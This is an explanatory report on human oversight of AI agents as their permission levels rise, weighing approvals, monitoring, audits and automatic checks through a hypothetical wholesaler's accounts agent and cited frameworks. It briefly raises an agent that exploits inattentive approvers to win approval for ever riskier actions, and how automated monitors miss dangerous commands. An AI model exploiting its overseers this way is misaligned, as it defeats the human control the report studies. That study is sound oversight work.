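# Which human checks remain necessary as an AI agent is given more authority

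## Permission levels, deployment stages and kinds of human check

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as files, databases, payment systems and messages, as well as producing text. Organisations rarely give an agent full authority at the start. They test it, then let it draft or advise, then let it act with a person's approval, and may eventually let it act alone within limits. People check its work along the way, which takes time. When an agent moves from drafting to acting, which of those people still need to check its work?

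A hypothetical wholesaler receives about 2,000 invoices a month from 300 suppliers. At first, its accounts agent only read each invoice and drafted a ledger entry. A clerk corrected and posted the entry, the finance manager released the payments, and someone phoned the supplier whenever a letter announced a new bank account. The company now wants the agent to do more of this work. The work falls into four action classes, which are groups of actions with similar consequences.

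| Action class | Actions a month | A typical error | What it takes to put right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading invoices | 2,000 | The agent misreads a total | Someone reads the invoice again |
| Editing ledger entries | 2,000 | A delivery charge goes to the wrong account | A correcting entry, easy until the accounts close |
| Paying known suppliers | 2,000 | An invoice gets paid twice | A refund or credit from a firm the company knows |
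| Changing suppliers' bank details | 5 | The agent accepts a forged letter | Later payments go to the forger, and the money is hard to recover |

### Capability, permission and exposure

An agent's capability is what it is technically able to do, and its permission level is what it may do without asking a person first. The accounts agent has been able to change bank details since someone connected it to the supplier file, but the company decides whether it may do so. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) likewise treats autonomy as a design decision that developers can make separately from capability.

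*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), written by ExxonMobil employees, describes two AI systems at the company that have less authority than they could technically handle. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling-sensor data. It could carry out whole repairs unsupervised, but a person approves the consequential ones, because a badly chosen job to reload missing data can corrupt other systems that depend on that data. The other helps engineers who have about 20,000 field reports a year to review. It only advises, because nobody can undo a wrong equipment size once the equipment is down a well. The company can raise or lower either system's permission level without reassessing its capability. The paper is evidence that a company can set permission separately from capability, but it doesn't yet show that doing so prevents errors, because it leaves evaluation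 of the scheme to future work.

A deployment stage is a step in the rollout, defined by the agent's permission level and its exposure. Exposure means whether the agent works on real or copied data and how many people use it. The four stages used here are test, advise, act with approval, and act within limits.

An agent's permission level and its exposure can change independently. Suppose that in January the agent drafts ledger entries from a copy of last year's books for one bookkeeper, and in March it drafts them from live invoices for six clerks. Its permission level is the same, because it still may not post entries, but its mistakes now reach six people with real deadlines, and strangers can send it documents. If the company instead kept the agent with one bookkeeper and twenty suppliers but let it post entries under £500 without asking, its permission would grow while its exposure stayed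 the same. Feng and colleagues similarly compare an agent that has only a calculator but runs all day unsupervised with one that has many tools but keeps stopping to ask. They also propose certificates that would cap an agent's autonomy and lapse when its tools or environment changed. On that view, the move from January to March calls for a new assessment even though the agent has no new authority.

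The idea of grading automation comes from work on underwater robots. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people could control remote vehicles and manipulators, and set out ten levels. At level 1 the human does everything. At level 5 the computer carries out its own suggestion if the human approves, at level 6 the human has a limited time to veto, at level 7 the computer acts and then informs the human, and at level 10 it acts and ignores the human. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) followed, on the premise that automation changes what people do rather than merely replacing it. The five-level schemes for AI agents of 2025 and 2026 take a similar approach. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) doubts that the original levels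 form a true ranking, since a computer that merely offers options has considerable power if the human has no other way to learn what the options are. An accounts agent that only picks which invoices a clerk should look at has this kind of power. The paper also notes that the 1978 table covered only "a single elemental decisive step" and that later researchers applied it to whole systems. The restriction to a single step is worth keeping, because a level describes one class of action much better than it describes a whole agent. The accounts agent can sensibly act within limits when it reads invoices but only advise on bank details.

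### The checks in order of time

A human check is any step at which a person examines an agent's plan, action, output, record or permissions and can change what happens. Sheridan divided a supervisor's work into planning, teaching the machine, monitoring, intervening and learning. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) apply this division to AI agents in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*. They argue that the more a process runs on its own, the less people can monitor it without defeating the purpose of that autonomy, so the useful human work moves to before and after the run.

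Testing comes first, together with a check of the environment. Staff give the accounts agent last year's invoices and a copied ledger, then compare its entries with the ones the clerks made. This can reveal consistent errors, such as booking credit notes as invoices, and access the agent does not need, such as a login to the bank. The test itself can do damage, so somebody has to confirm before the first run that the ledger is a copy and that the payment tool cannot send real payments. The larger weakness is that testing happens before deployment and cannot cover everything the agent might do afterwards. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), nobody can list all the action sequences of a system whose purpose is flexibility, and reliable coverage of multi-step behaviour costs more than most deployers can afford. Sandboxes, which limit what an agent can affect, make it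 easier to oversee, but as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes, they do not always suit a system that must act directly in the world. The accounts agent must do this when it pays a supplier.

Next, someone with authority over the accounts sets the permission level for each action class and checks that none is wider than the job needs. Singapore's framework for agentic AI, as summarised in FutureCIO's *Singapore unveils new Model AI Governance Framework for agentic AI*, likewise lists limits on an agent's autonomy, tools and data before the checkpoints that require human approval. Baum and colleagues argue that oversight should centre on this kind of advance decision. Their example is a research leader whose agent handles dozens of messages an hour. Approving each reply would make the agent useless to her, so she sets its rules, its values and the conditions for escalation (handing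 a decision to a person) in advance, then revises them after reading the logs. This is a philosophical argument, not a trial, and rules set in advance do not stop mistakes that fall within them. A £5,000 limit stops a mistaken payment of £50,000 but allows one of £4,900, and lowering the limit afterwards does not recover the money.

Under plan approval, a person accepts or rejects the agent's plan before work begins. The finance manager reads that the agent is about to pay every overdue invoice, and objects that three of them are in dispute. But the plan doesn't show the amounts the agent will later pass to the payment tool, so she could approve a sound plan to pay the March invoices and the agent could still enter £14,500 instead of £1,450. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) makes the general point that a user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a low-level error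 in what the agent sends to a tool.

Agents also depart from plans. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. They found that participants relied heavily on the plan when reviewing the result, as though it accurately recorded what the agent had done. Yet one participant had learned "as a hard lesson" that an agent could make an important technical decision in one part of a project and, hours later, forget it and make a different one. Twelve of the 17 worked for Microsoft, the researchers' own employer, so the sample is narrow, though these developers probably know their tools better than most accounts clerks would.

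Action approval means that a person approves or rejects a single action before it runs. It is the last point at which someone can stop a payment, with the amount and account number in view. If the agent asks after the money has gone, the request only notifies the person, who can no longer stop the payment. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) treats later review of financial transactions, emails to third parties and changes to live databases as insufficient wherever being unable to undo the action leaves an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. To avoid a bottleneck, it proposes that software hold back only the actions that depend on the one awaiting approval and let the rest continue.

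Action approval comes too late if earlier actions have already altered what the approver sees. Suppose the agent changed a supplier's bank details last week because of a forged letter. This week's payment request shows a familiar name and a correct amount, so even a careful manager could approve it. A telephone call to the supplier before the bank details were changed would have helped. That check belongs to a different action class from the payment.

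A person can also watch the agent while it works, with the power to stop it, revoke its credentials and restore a safe state. Live monitoring suits faults that build up over minutes, such as an agent posting the same invoice repeatedly, but it is too slow to stop a payment that takes one second. Watchers also lose focus and get used to anomalies, as Baum and colleagues note. The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely watched their agents at all. The researchers guess that this was because the developers had split their work into small tasks that finished quickly, which would not apply to an agent that runs all night. Stepping in did not always help either. One developer could not get an agent back on track by redirecting it, and had to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

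Output review happens after the work is complete but before it takes effect, as when a bookkeeper checks a batch of ledger entries before posting them. She can find a wrong account or a missing invoice, but she can't prevent anything the agent did along the way, such as sending a supplier an email that disputed a bill. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a paper on policing, raises the more basic objection that to find an error in an analysis, the reviewer must already know the right analysis or work it out independently, so the system saves nothing. This seems largely right for work that depends heavily on judgement. It is much weaker for the ledger, where the bookkeeper has the invoice at hand and can compare two figures faster than she could key them in. The two ExxonMobil systems differ in the same way, since staff can check the repaired sensor data against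 a source but the engineers have no outside record that would confirm the advisory system's findings. Even easy reviews may have to be repeated. Some of the interviewed developers re-read everything after each correction, because the agent might have changed something else as well.

In a sampled audit, a person examines a selection of completed actions. This is too late to prevent the errors in the sample, but it can prevent more of the same kind, so the method works for frequent and cheap errors, such as a delivery charge that the agent has booked to the wrong account all quarter. It works badly for rare and expensive ones. If there are five changes of bank details a month and the auditor draws 2% of all actions at random, such a change will appear in the sample about once every ten months, and most of those changes will be genuine.

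Incident review traces a known harm back to its cause. It comes too late to prevent that harm, but it can help the company prevent others, perhaps by adding a test that staff should have run or removing a permission that the agent should not have had. It depends on records kept before the incident.

### Why one list does not fit every stage

Suppose the wholesaler keeps a single list of checks through the whole rollout, and the list requires approval for every action. The agent takes about 6,000 actions a month, so at half a minute each, the approvals take 50 hours. Two-thirds of them are for reading invoices and editing ledger entries, where a clerk could easily correct mistakes later. The five changes to bank details get the same half-minute each. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) notes that excessive oversight uses up the gain from delegating, and that the quality of review can fall when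 requests come too often or under time pressure.

Suppose the wholesaler keeps its list of checks from the advise stage, when a clerk reviews each draft before posting it and an auditor takes a sample at the end of the month. Once the agent posts and pays by itself, both checks are still on the list, but the clerk has no draft to review and the auditor may not see a payment until four weeks after the money left.

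People who configure their own agents already seem to vary the checks by type of action. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) examines a public collection of "loops", written specifications that replace step-by-step prompts. Human approval appears in 36% of them, concentrated on actions that are destructive, touch live systems, involve money or reach outsiders. Because the figure counts only what people wrote down, it does not measure how many bad actions the approvals stopped. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* also treats human involvement as most valuable at decision boundaries and anomalies, but its examples do not establish where to set the threshold for involving a person, especially when one operator supervises many agents at once.

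## Frameworks that tie the human's role to the permission level

Several frameworks are designed to set in advance how involved a person should be, by sorting agents into numbered levels and giving the person a different role at each. Feng and colleagues define their levels by the user's role, while Zheng and colleagues rate what a system can do and then ask how much authority the organisation is willing to be accountable for.

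### Five roles for the user

In an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Feng and colleagues imagine one agent at five levels. The agent can browse the web, run code and write documents. At every level, its user wants to understand how generative AI has affected the US economy since 2022, and only the division of work between her and the agent changes.

At level 1 the user is an operator. She plans the research and does most of it, and the agent suggests search terms or summarises a report when she asks. At level 2 she is a collaborator. She edits the agent's plan and splits the tasks with it, perhaps leaving the reading to the agent while she analyses the data, and she can take over if it starts citing papers that do not exist. At level 3 she is a consultant. The agent plans and does most of the work, and asks for her knowledge and preferences. She can pause it and request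 changes, but may have no way to take over or edit the results herself. At level 4 she is an approver. The agent shows her its plan for information only, and comes back to her when it is stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential. At level 5 she is an observer who can read the activity logs and press an emergency off switch.

When the user moves from consultant to approver, the agent asks her a different kind of question. A level 3 agent might ask what sort of report she wants, whereas a level 4 agent chooses a format and asks her to confirm it. At the wholesaler, a level 3 agent would ask the finance manager which suppliers to pay first, and a level 4 agent would ask her to approve a list of 40 payments. If one of the 40 invoices is in dispute, she has to notice that herself before she can object.

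Feng and colleagues recognise that such approvals can become meaningless. For level 4, they leave open how designers can stop disengaged users from approving everything, and how anyone would detect an agent that exploited this to win approval for increasingly risky actions. They also ask how an agent can reliably recognise a consequential action. Even a well-behaved accounts agent might treat a new bank account number as a routine update to a supplier's record and not request approval. Level 4 lets users list in advance the actions that need approval, which helps, but the list covers only the actions they anticipated.

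They also give an example of how requiring approval may do little to reduce risk. Some AI companies treat an agent's ability to earn money by itself as a warning sign. A level 4 agent might not show this ability when a level 5 agent does, only because the level 4 agent has to stop for permission. If its user would simply click yes, the two agents carry much the same risk.

They suspect that the risks of level 5 outweigh its benefits in most cases, except in closed environments or when the information is so complex that a person's interventions would make the result worse. A company that wanted to drop its checks because of complexity would first need to measure whether its staff's interventions made results worse.

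Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation" to determine an agent's level. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it misses a chosen success rate, a standby user gives approvals, then advice, then more active help, until the agent reaches that rate. The least help it needs determines its level. The proposal is so far a sketch without results. The test could give the same level to an agent that fails alone because its designers made it stop for permission and to one that fails because it can't do the work. A success rate also doesn't show which tasks went wrong. An accounts agent that handles 98% of its tasks correctly might have misread some totals in the other 2%, or accepted forged letters.

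### Capability as an upper limit

Zheng and colleagues say these five roles describe the human's part clearly, but object that they come with no procedure for choosing between them. In their own framework, capability runs from C1 to C5 and allowed autonomy, which corresponds to the permission level, runs from A1 to A5.

| Number | What a system with this capability (C) can do | What the person does at this allowed level (A) |
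|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recognise patterns and return a result when someone calls it | Does the task, calling the agent for single steps |
| 2 | Reason well enough to advise, as in forecasting | Instructs the agent, decides, and carries out every action |
| 3 | Plan and use tools to complete a defined task, such as analysing a dataset | Supervises while the agent acts |
| 4 | Work out the tasks from a goal, such as a market report | Sets goals and constraints beforehand, then handles exceptions |
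| 5 | Run a whole operation and adapt to changes | Sets policy and stays out of individual decisions |

Reviewers first rate the system's capability, which sets the highest permission level they may consider. A C3 system, for example, can have A3 at most. They then weigh the possible impact, whether people can reverse the actions, who would be accountable, and what would limit the damage. If they judge the risk unacceptable, they consider a lower level, down to A1. If even A1 is too risky, the company has to redesign the system instead of deploying it.

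The question about risk is the hardest to answer. ExxonMobil answers it with questionnaires and trained advisers it already had from two years of reviewing other AI projects. Zheng and colleagues suggest that other organisations use their existing risk process or create one. A company can therefore copy the order of the steps but still has to decide for itself how much risk is too much.

The capability limit makes sense for an adviser that reasons too poorly to act, but it fits simple software less well. A spam filter recognises patterns, which would put it at C1 and restrict it to working when a person calls it, yet spam filters sort mail all day without human input. Zheng and colleagues themselves write that a less capable system may have more freedom within a tightly constrained scope, which is hard to reconcile with the limit. Feng and colleagues state that a weak agent can act autonomously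 on simple, well-defined tasks. This seems right for the wholesaler, where a program can read invoice totals unattended without being able to plan.

### How checking moves from the action to the rule

At A3 an agent's actions need a person's approval, unless they are reversible or there is some other way to limit the harm. Programmers can restore an earlier version of their code, for instance, but nobody can undo a command to a chemical plant. The supervisor can interrupt the work at any point. At A4 nobody approves individual actions, even irreversible ones. People set the goals, success criteria and limits beforehand, and remain available if the agent escalates. At A5 the organisation authorises a policy and the agent decides within it, without human intervention.

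At the wholesaler, the finance manager would approve each payment run under A3. Under A4 she would instead write a rule, such as "pay any invoice under £5,000 that matches an order and a delivery note". If she forgets to add that each order may be paid for only once, the agent will pay twice whenever a supplier sends an invoice twice, and nobody will be checking the individual payments. This is why Zheng and colleagues expect failures at A4 to come more often from the design than from the execution. Under A5 the finance director might authorise a policy of keeping two months' cash in reserve and let the agent decide whom to pay and when. Zheng and colleagues expect most real applications to stay between A1 and A3.

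They do not list the checks that come and go at each level, but most of these follow from their descriptions.

| Level | Checks that end | Checks that move | Checks that begin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, "hands on" | None, since this is the starting point | None | Tests before use; the user inspects each result |
| A2, "instructions on" | Inspection of every intermediate result | Later: the user reviews a complete recommendation | A person's decision on each recommendation |
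| A3, "eyes on" | Review of every proposal before a person carries it out | Later: people review reversible actions after they run | Approval of consequential actions; live monitoring; tests of the undo function |
| A4, "mind on" | Approval of individual actions; step-by-step monitoring | Earlier: the approver's judgement goes into goals and limits | Review of those goals and limits; answers to escalations; audits of finished work |
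| A5, "mind off" | Approval of goals for each piece of work; routine answers to escalations | Earlier still: judgement goes into policy | Formal authorisation of the policy; regular decisions on whether to renew it |

The audits at A4 and the renewals at A5 go beyond what Zheng and colleagues require, but without an audit the finance manager might learn about the gap in her rule only when an honest supplier returned some money. In *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents*, Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026) describe four stages, from agents that only assist to "governed autonomy", and keep monitoring, audits, the power to intervene and rollback at all of them. That is stricter than A5, which has neither human intervention nor routine reversibility. A company can easily keep monitoring and audits, but it can't keep rollback for actions that were never reversible. For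 example, the email agent that Cheng and colleagues present as an illustration, not a deployment, can't reliably take back a message once it has gone to a customer.

The level numbers also mean different things in different frameworks. In Feng and colleagues' scheme, an approver still signs off on consequential actions at level 4, whereas nobody does at A4, so level 4 is closer to A3. Two managers could agree that an agent belongs at "level 4" but disagree about whether anyone approves its payments.

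### Why ExxonMobil holds two systems below their limits

In ExxonMobil's data-repair system, a supervising agent receives a request in ordinary language and passes it to specialist agents. When someone asks the system to find and fix gaps in the drilling data, one specialist locates a gap, another reads the job logs to diagnose the cause, and another starts a job that reloads the missing data. Each specialist normally takes three or four reasoning steps, because language models are less reliable over longer chains. The individual specialists are at C3, but the whole system is at C4 because it turns one goal into several tasks and combines the results. It is not at C5 because it does not continuously monitor itself and adapt.

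The company holds the agent at A3, so a supervisor approves the consequential repairs, monitors the results and can intervene. A badly chosen reloading job could corrupt data that other systems use, and it could also waste computing power or lower data quality without anyone noticing. A3 was still acceptable because staff can compare the output with an independent source, follow the short chains of reasoning and reverse repairs. The software also limits how many times an agent can repeat a step, carries the user's identity through to each tool and keeps a log that nobody can alter. The company could equally have chosen A2, with the agent recommending repairs and staff carrying them out, and moved up once its rollback tools had matured. It ruled out A4 because it would not accept unsupervised work on a platform that production depends on.

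Reversibility offers limited protection here because staff can reverse a bad repair only after someone notices it, and by then other systems may have used the data. Requiring approval before a large reloading job protects against damage that staff would otherwise discover too late, while the undo function can handle small repairs.

The oilfield adviser answers engineers' questions about wells. Its supervising agent sends each question to one specialist. Some specialists search databases, operating procedures or engineering drawings, and others look for signs of equipment failure in job reports, track measurements over time, or calculate the right size of tubing. Fixed software checks, some based on the laws of physics, test the findings. The system can plan and use tools, which puts it at C3, with some signs of C4. But the supervising agent follows an established routine instead of breaking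 an open-ended goal into tasks the way the data-repair system does.

ExxonMobil keeps the adviser at A2 because its conclusions are hard to confirm and most actions in an oil well are permanent. Interpreting the reports also takes experience that is hard to write down. Zheng and colleagues argue that a failure at A2 is only a flawed recommendation, which an engineer can catch.

That argument is weaker than it looks because, without an outside record, the engineer has only the software checks and her own judgement to catch an error. The advice can also change her decision, a danger that Zheng and colleagues list at A2. A2 stops the system from acting by itself, but whether it keeps tubing of the wrong size out of a well depends on how often engineers form their own view before reading the advice. The paper has no figures on this.

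The two systems differ in both reversibility and verifiability, so comparing them can't show which matters more. Some of the wholesaler's tasks have only one of these properties. A change of bank details is easy to verify by telephone, but the payments that follow are hard to recover. An estimate that a customer will never pay a debt is hard to verify, because no document shows today whether the customer will pay, but the company can reverse the ledger entry. An approver would be guessing along with the agent, so a review next quarter, when the company knows whether the customer has paid, would be more useful than an approval now.

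### Permission that depends on current evidence

A company needs to know when to lower an agent's permission level. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, argues that an agent's authority should shrink whenever the evidence behind it stops applying. A genuine test result can become irrelevant when conditions change. Suppose a trading agent passed its tests in calm markets. If prices start to swing wildly, the agent is the same as before, but nobody has tested it under these conditions.

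In this scheme, software works out which claims about the agent the current evidence supports. The organisation's policy then turns those claims into permissions, which can never exceed a ceiling that the responsible person has declared. Shajari built a prototype around an open-source trading program with a simulated broker. The declared ceiling was $30,000 an order, and the policy at first let the agent place live orders of up to $10,000 by itself. When the test switched the market to unfamiliar conditions, the agent could no longer trade live and could only propose simulated orders of up to $1,000, which needed human approval. Its permissions returned when the market went back to normal. As a control, the test also changed the colour theme of a dashboard, which did not affect the permissions.

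Another test applied a policy that tolerated more risk to the same evidence, and the agent kept trading live with a $5,000 limit. Evidence alone therefore doesn't determine the permission level, and a person still has to decide how much risk to accept.

The prototype also blocked an order that it had authorised before the agent's permissions shrank. The same principle would be useful for human approvals. Suppose the finance manager approves a payment on Friday and it waits in a queue until Monday. On Saturday the supplier reports that someone has broken into its email. The approval should then lapse, so that she looks at the payment again. Shajari describes a mechanism for withdrawing approval from a single order in this way, but the prototype does not include it.

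Shajari suggests that an agent's authority may need to fall faster than it rises, perhaps with a waiting period to stop it from repeatedly moving up and down. The agent may produce evidence, but it must not judge whether that evidence is good enough for its own promotion. Success in simulated trading is weak evidence of how real orders move prices or what happens when a broker's system fails. The prototype showed an agent recovering permissions it had held before, but not gradually earning new ones.

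The evidence is thin for such a large claim. One person, who has patents pending on related ideas, designed the framework, the prototype and the tests. The tests also gave the software each change directly, so they do not show whether it would notice a change by itself. If it misses one, the old permissions stay in force. For example, the wholesaler might buy a rival whose suppliers send handwritten invoices, which the agent's test results would not cover. The people arranging the purchase might not think to tell whoever sets the agent's permissions. Somebody at the wholesaler would need to keep a record of the conditions the agent's tests covered and compare it with the agent's current work.

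### How far to trust the levels

None of these frameworks has outcome data showing that its levels are set correctly. Feng and colleagues call their scenarios descriptive, not prescriptive. Zheng and colleagues say their two deployments show that the framework manages risk effectively, but they report no count of errors or near misses and no comparison with another level. It is unknown whether other reviewers would have assigned the same levels, although consistency was one of the framework's aims. Zheng and colleagues plan to study how these judgements vary across applications and to refine the levels. A company could run a small version of that study by giving two groups of reviewers the same description of an agent.

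The levels may be useful even if they predict nothing. Zheng and colleagues wanted something simple enough for lawyers, risk staff and engineers to use together, and they report that five levels have worked well inside the company. That is a reasonable benefit to claim for a shared vocabulary, but it doesn't justify removing a human check.

A single label for a whole system causes more trouble in practice. If the wholesaler labels its accounts agent by its riskiest work, the agent stays at A2 and clerks post 2,000 ledger entries a month themselves. If the wholesaler labels it by its most common work, the agent might reach A4, and five changes of bank details would go through without approval among some 6,000 other actions. A3 allows a mixture, but it is so broad that one A3 agent might need approval for everything while another needs none and has an undo button.

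The frameworks already go part of the way towards setting a permission level for each class of action. Zheng and colleagues say that each workflow in the oilfield adviser could advance to A3 separately, once automatic checks are good enough for small, reversible tasks. Feng and colleagues let the user choose which actions need approval at level 4. Shajari rejects a single trust score, so an agent could be allowed to make small trades in a few shares but not to borrow or transfer money. Setting permissions by class would let a company give an agent more authority over one class at a time and permanently require a person's approval for a few.

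Permissions that seem safe individually can still be unsafe in combination. Zheng and colleagues insist on rating the capability of a whole system because its parts can do more together than any of them can alone, and the same caution applies to permissions. Suppose the wholesaler lets its agent update suppliers' telephone numbers without approval, since a wrong number seems harmless, but requires a call to the supplier before any change of bank details. A forger could send a new telephone number first and new bank details a week later, then answer the clerk's call and confirm the change. Shajari leaves to future work the related problem of several agents taking separately authorised actions that add up to something unsafe. Whoever sets the wholesaler's permissions would have to look at the four action classes together and ask whether an action in one could defeat the check on another.

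## Calculating when a check is worth keeping and when an agent has earned more authority

Zheng and colleagues leave each organisation to judge how much risk is too much. For a single class of actions, a company can calculate part of the answer. Every human check costs money, but it saves money only when the action was wrong and the person checking noticed.

### The expected-loss rule

Suppose the accounts agent is about to pay a supplier. Call the chance that the payment is wrong p, and the loss from a wrong payment L. If nobody checks, the company expects to lose p × L on each payment.

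Now suppose a clerk approves each payment first. Her time costs c whether or not anything is wrong. She catches a wrong payment with probability d, so the ones she misses still cost p × (1 − d) × L on average. She also blocks a correct payment with probability f, and each time this costs w, because the supplier complains and someone has to release the money by hand. Only a share 1 − p of payments is correct, so these mistakes cost (1 − p) × f × w on average. With the check, the company expects to lose this much on each payment:

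c + p × (1 − d) × L + (1 − p) × f × w

The check pays when that total is smaller than p × L, which simplifies to:

p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × f × w

The left side is the loss the clerk prevents, and the right side is the cost of her checking.

Suppose one payment in 500 is wrong (p = 0.002), and a wrong payment costs £2,000. The clerk spends two minutes on each approval, which costs £1, and blocks 1% of correct payments, which costs £10 each time. Checking therefore costs about £1.10 per payment. If she catches 60% of wrong payments, she prevents £2.40 of loss per payment, so the check is worth keeping. If she catches 13.6%, she prevents only 54p, and it isn't. The 13.6% comes from an experiment on a coding agent in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), though clerks may do better or worse with payments. Over 2,000 payments a month, the check saves the company about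 £2,600 at the 60% rate and loses it about £1,100 at the 13.6% rate. The check breaks even if she catches about 27% of wrong payments.

The table keeps c, f and w the same and changes the rest.

| Case | p | d | L | Loss prevented per action | Does a £1.10 check pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment, attentive clerk | 0.002 | 0.6 | £2,000 | £2.40 | Yes |
| Payment, inattentive clerk | 0.002 | 0.136 | £2,000 | £0.54 | No |
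| Payment, after an automatic check | 0.00022 | 0.052 | £2,000 | £0.02 | No |
| Large loss, inattentive clerk | 0.002 | 0.136 | £200,000 | £54.40 | Yes |
| Large loss, after an automatic check | 0.00022 | 0.052 | £200,000 | £2.28 | Yes, narrowly |

A forged change of bank details might lead to a loss of £200,000 if several large payments go to the wrong account before anyone notices. Even the inattentive clerk's check then saves many times the £1.10 it costs. But the company would do better to improve the check than to rely on her. If a telephone call to the supplier costs £10 and catches 90% of wrong changes, it prevents an average of £360 of loss per change.

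*Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) describes the usual, simpler version of this calculation, in which a case goes to review whenever the chance of a fault exceeds the cost of review divided by the loss. For the payments, this threshold is £1 divided by £2,000, or 0.05%, so an agent with an error rate of 0.2% clearly needs review. But this version assumes a reviewer who catches every fault and never blocks good work. With the inattentive clerk, the threshold is about 0.4%, and the same agent falls below it. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, proves a similar rule that allows for errors left over after review. No single confidence threshold therefore suits every field on an invoice, because the fields differ in what an error costs and in how well people catch it.

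### When software checks first

An automatic check is software, often another AI model, that allows or blocks an action in place of a person. If it works well, few wrong actions reach the clerk, so p is lower. In Anthropic's experiment d was lower too, because the dangerous commands that got past the software were also harder for people to recognise. The automatic check blocked 937 of 1,053 dangerous commands, and people stopped only 6 of the 116 that it let through, or about 5%. If the mistakes of people and software had been unrelated, people would have stopped about 16.

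Applied to the payments, these figures reduce p from 0.002 to about 0.00022 and d to about 0.052, so the clerk prevents £0.02 of loss per payment. Even if she still caught 60% of the remaining errors, she would prevent only £0.26. At £200,000 the check still saves more than it costs, but the margin depends on six commands in a coding study, and a slightly different result there would have made the check cost more than it saves.

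The clerk is more useful if the software chooses which payments she reviews. Suppose it escalates 40 of the month's 2,000 payments, and those 40 contain 89% of the wrong ones. About one in eleven of the payments she reviews is then wrong. She prevents about £24 of loss per review, even if she catches only 13.6% of the wrong payments she sees. The company pays for 40 reviews instead of 2,000, and she has time to do them properly.

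### Why the numbers move

The rule treats its quantities as fixed, but some depend on how many checks the company requires. Anthropic's testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. At those rates, the prevented loss in the illustrative payments falls from 68p to 20p. Adding low-value approvals can therefore make the valuable ones in the same queue less effective.

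The cost of a review also depends on what else is waiting. *Queue & AI* (2026) models a reviewer whose time is scarce, and includes the delay to other tasks in the cost of each review. Suppose that at the end of the month, when the clerk also has to close the accounts, this delay raises the cost of an approval from £1 to £3. That is more than the £2.40 the attentive clerk's check is worth. The company could move those approvals to a quieter week if the suppliers can wait.

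Losses can also grow, because later actions build on earlier ones. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) accounts for this in a model of what share of actions should go unreviewed. If the harm from an unreviewed action is about a third of the cost of reviewing it, no review would be justified when each action is considered alone. In the model, it is worth reviewing about a fifth of actions, because errors spread through other unreviewed actions. When the harm is four-fifths of the review cost, it is worth reviewing almost all of them. These shares depend on an assumed rate of spread, as the authors acknowledge, so a company can't copy them. But the model shows why an auditor should keep sampling ledger entries even when an error in any one of them would seem to cost less than checking it.

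A partial check can save time even when a full check doesn't. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), AI reviewers checked AI drafts containing planted errors. Checking every line took 27 minutes and a missed error wasted 10 hours, so a full check saved time only if more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error. But a single three-minute lookup caught about a third of the planted errors, because the reviewers were fairly good at choosing where to look. At an error rate of 2%, a full check would take 27 minutes to save an average of 12, while one lookup would take three minutes to save about four. People may choose less well than these models did, but a clerk's check of only the account number and the amount may be worth keeping even when a full review of every payment is not.

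An average loss also doesn't show how bad the worst case is. The rule treats a 1 in 500 chance of losing £200,000 as equal to a certain loss of £400. A wholesaler that would go bankrupt after losing £200,000 has reason to keep a check that the rule would drop.

### What belongs in the record

The rule needs a value for p, which a company that has just installed an agent doesn't have. Approvals help the company estimate it by showing how often the agent is wrong, so a check may be worth running for a few months even if it costs more than it saves.

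Promotion means raising the agent's permission level for one action class. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, argues that promotion in each class should depend on the agent's record in that class, since hundreds of clean service restarts are no evidence that an agent can safely replace passwords. In Jarmak's setup, agents may restart services without asking but must get confirmation every time before deleting a branch of code. Likewise, 2,000 correct ledger entries at the wholesaler would not count towards permission to change bank details.

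The record should include every proposal, whatever the outcome. Suppose the agent proposes 100 payments. The finance manager approves 80 unchanged, corrects and approves 12, rejects 5, and doesn't reach the other 3 before they time out. If the company counts only the payments that went ahead, its approval rate is 100%. The unmodified approval rate, the share of proposals she approved without changes, is 80%. This figure is more useful because, without her, the agent would have made the 12 payments she corrected with their errors still in them. The record should also show what she changed, because correcting the amount matters more than correcting a typing error in the payment reference.

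Even the unmodified approval rate depends partly on the reviewer. With the illustrative numbers above, four of the month's 2,000 payments are wrong. The inattentive clerk catches one wrong payment about every two months, but she blocks about 20 correct payments every month. Her unmodified approval rate is 99% whether the agent makes four errors or none.

A company therefore needs to know how each action turned out, which may take time. Jarmak points out that a restart command can finish without an error even though the service never recovers. Similarly, the bank may accept a duplicate payment, and nobody may notice until the supplier's statement arrives the following month. The accounts team should then add the discovery to that payment's record, and should not count March's payments as correct until the March statements are in. If reviewers approve more actions without changes and more actions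 are later reversed, Jarmak counts this against giving the agent more authority, since the reviewers may have become less careful.

Before the agent takes over more of an action, Jarmak would also test whether reviewers understand that action by asking what it will affect and how to undo it. For example, the manager might have to explain how she would recover a payment sent to the wrong firm. If she can't, the company isn't ready to let the agent pay unsupervised, even if its payments have been correct so far.

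### How many cases are enough

One threshold in circulation for giving an agent more authority is that reviewers approve about 95% of its work without changes. Jarmak traces this figure to a single practitioner's article, which reports no measurements to support it. An approval rate also means little without the number of cases. An agent whose true rate was only 60% would get at least nine out of ten approved unchanged about one time in twenty, but would almost never get at least 90 out of 100.

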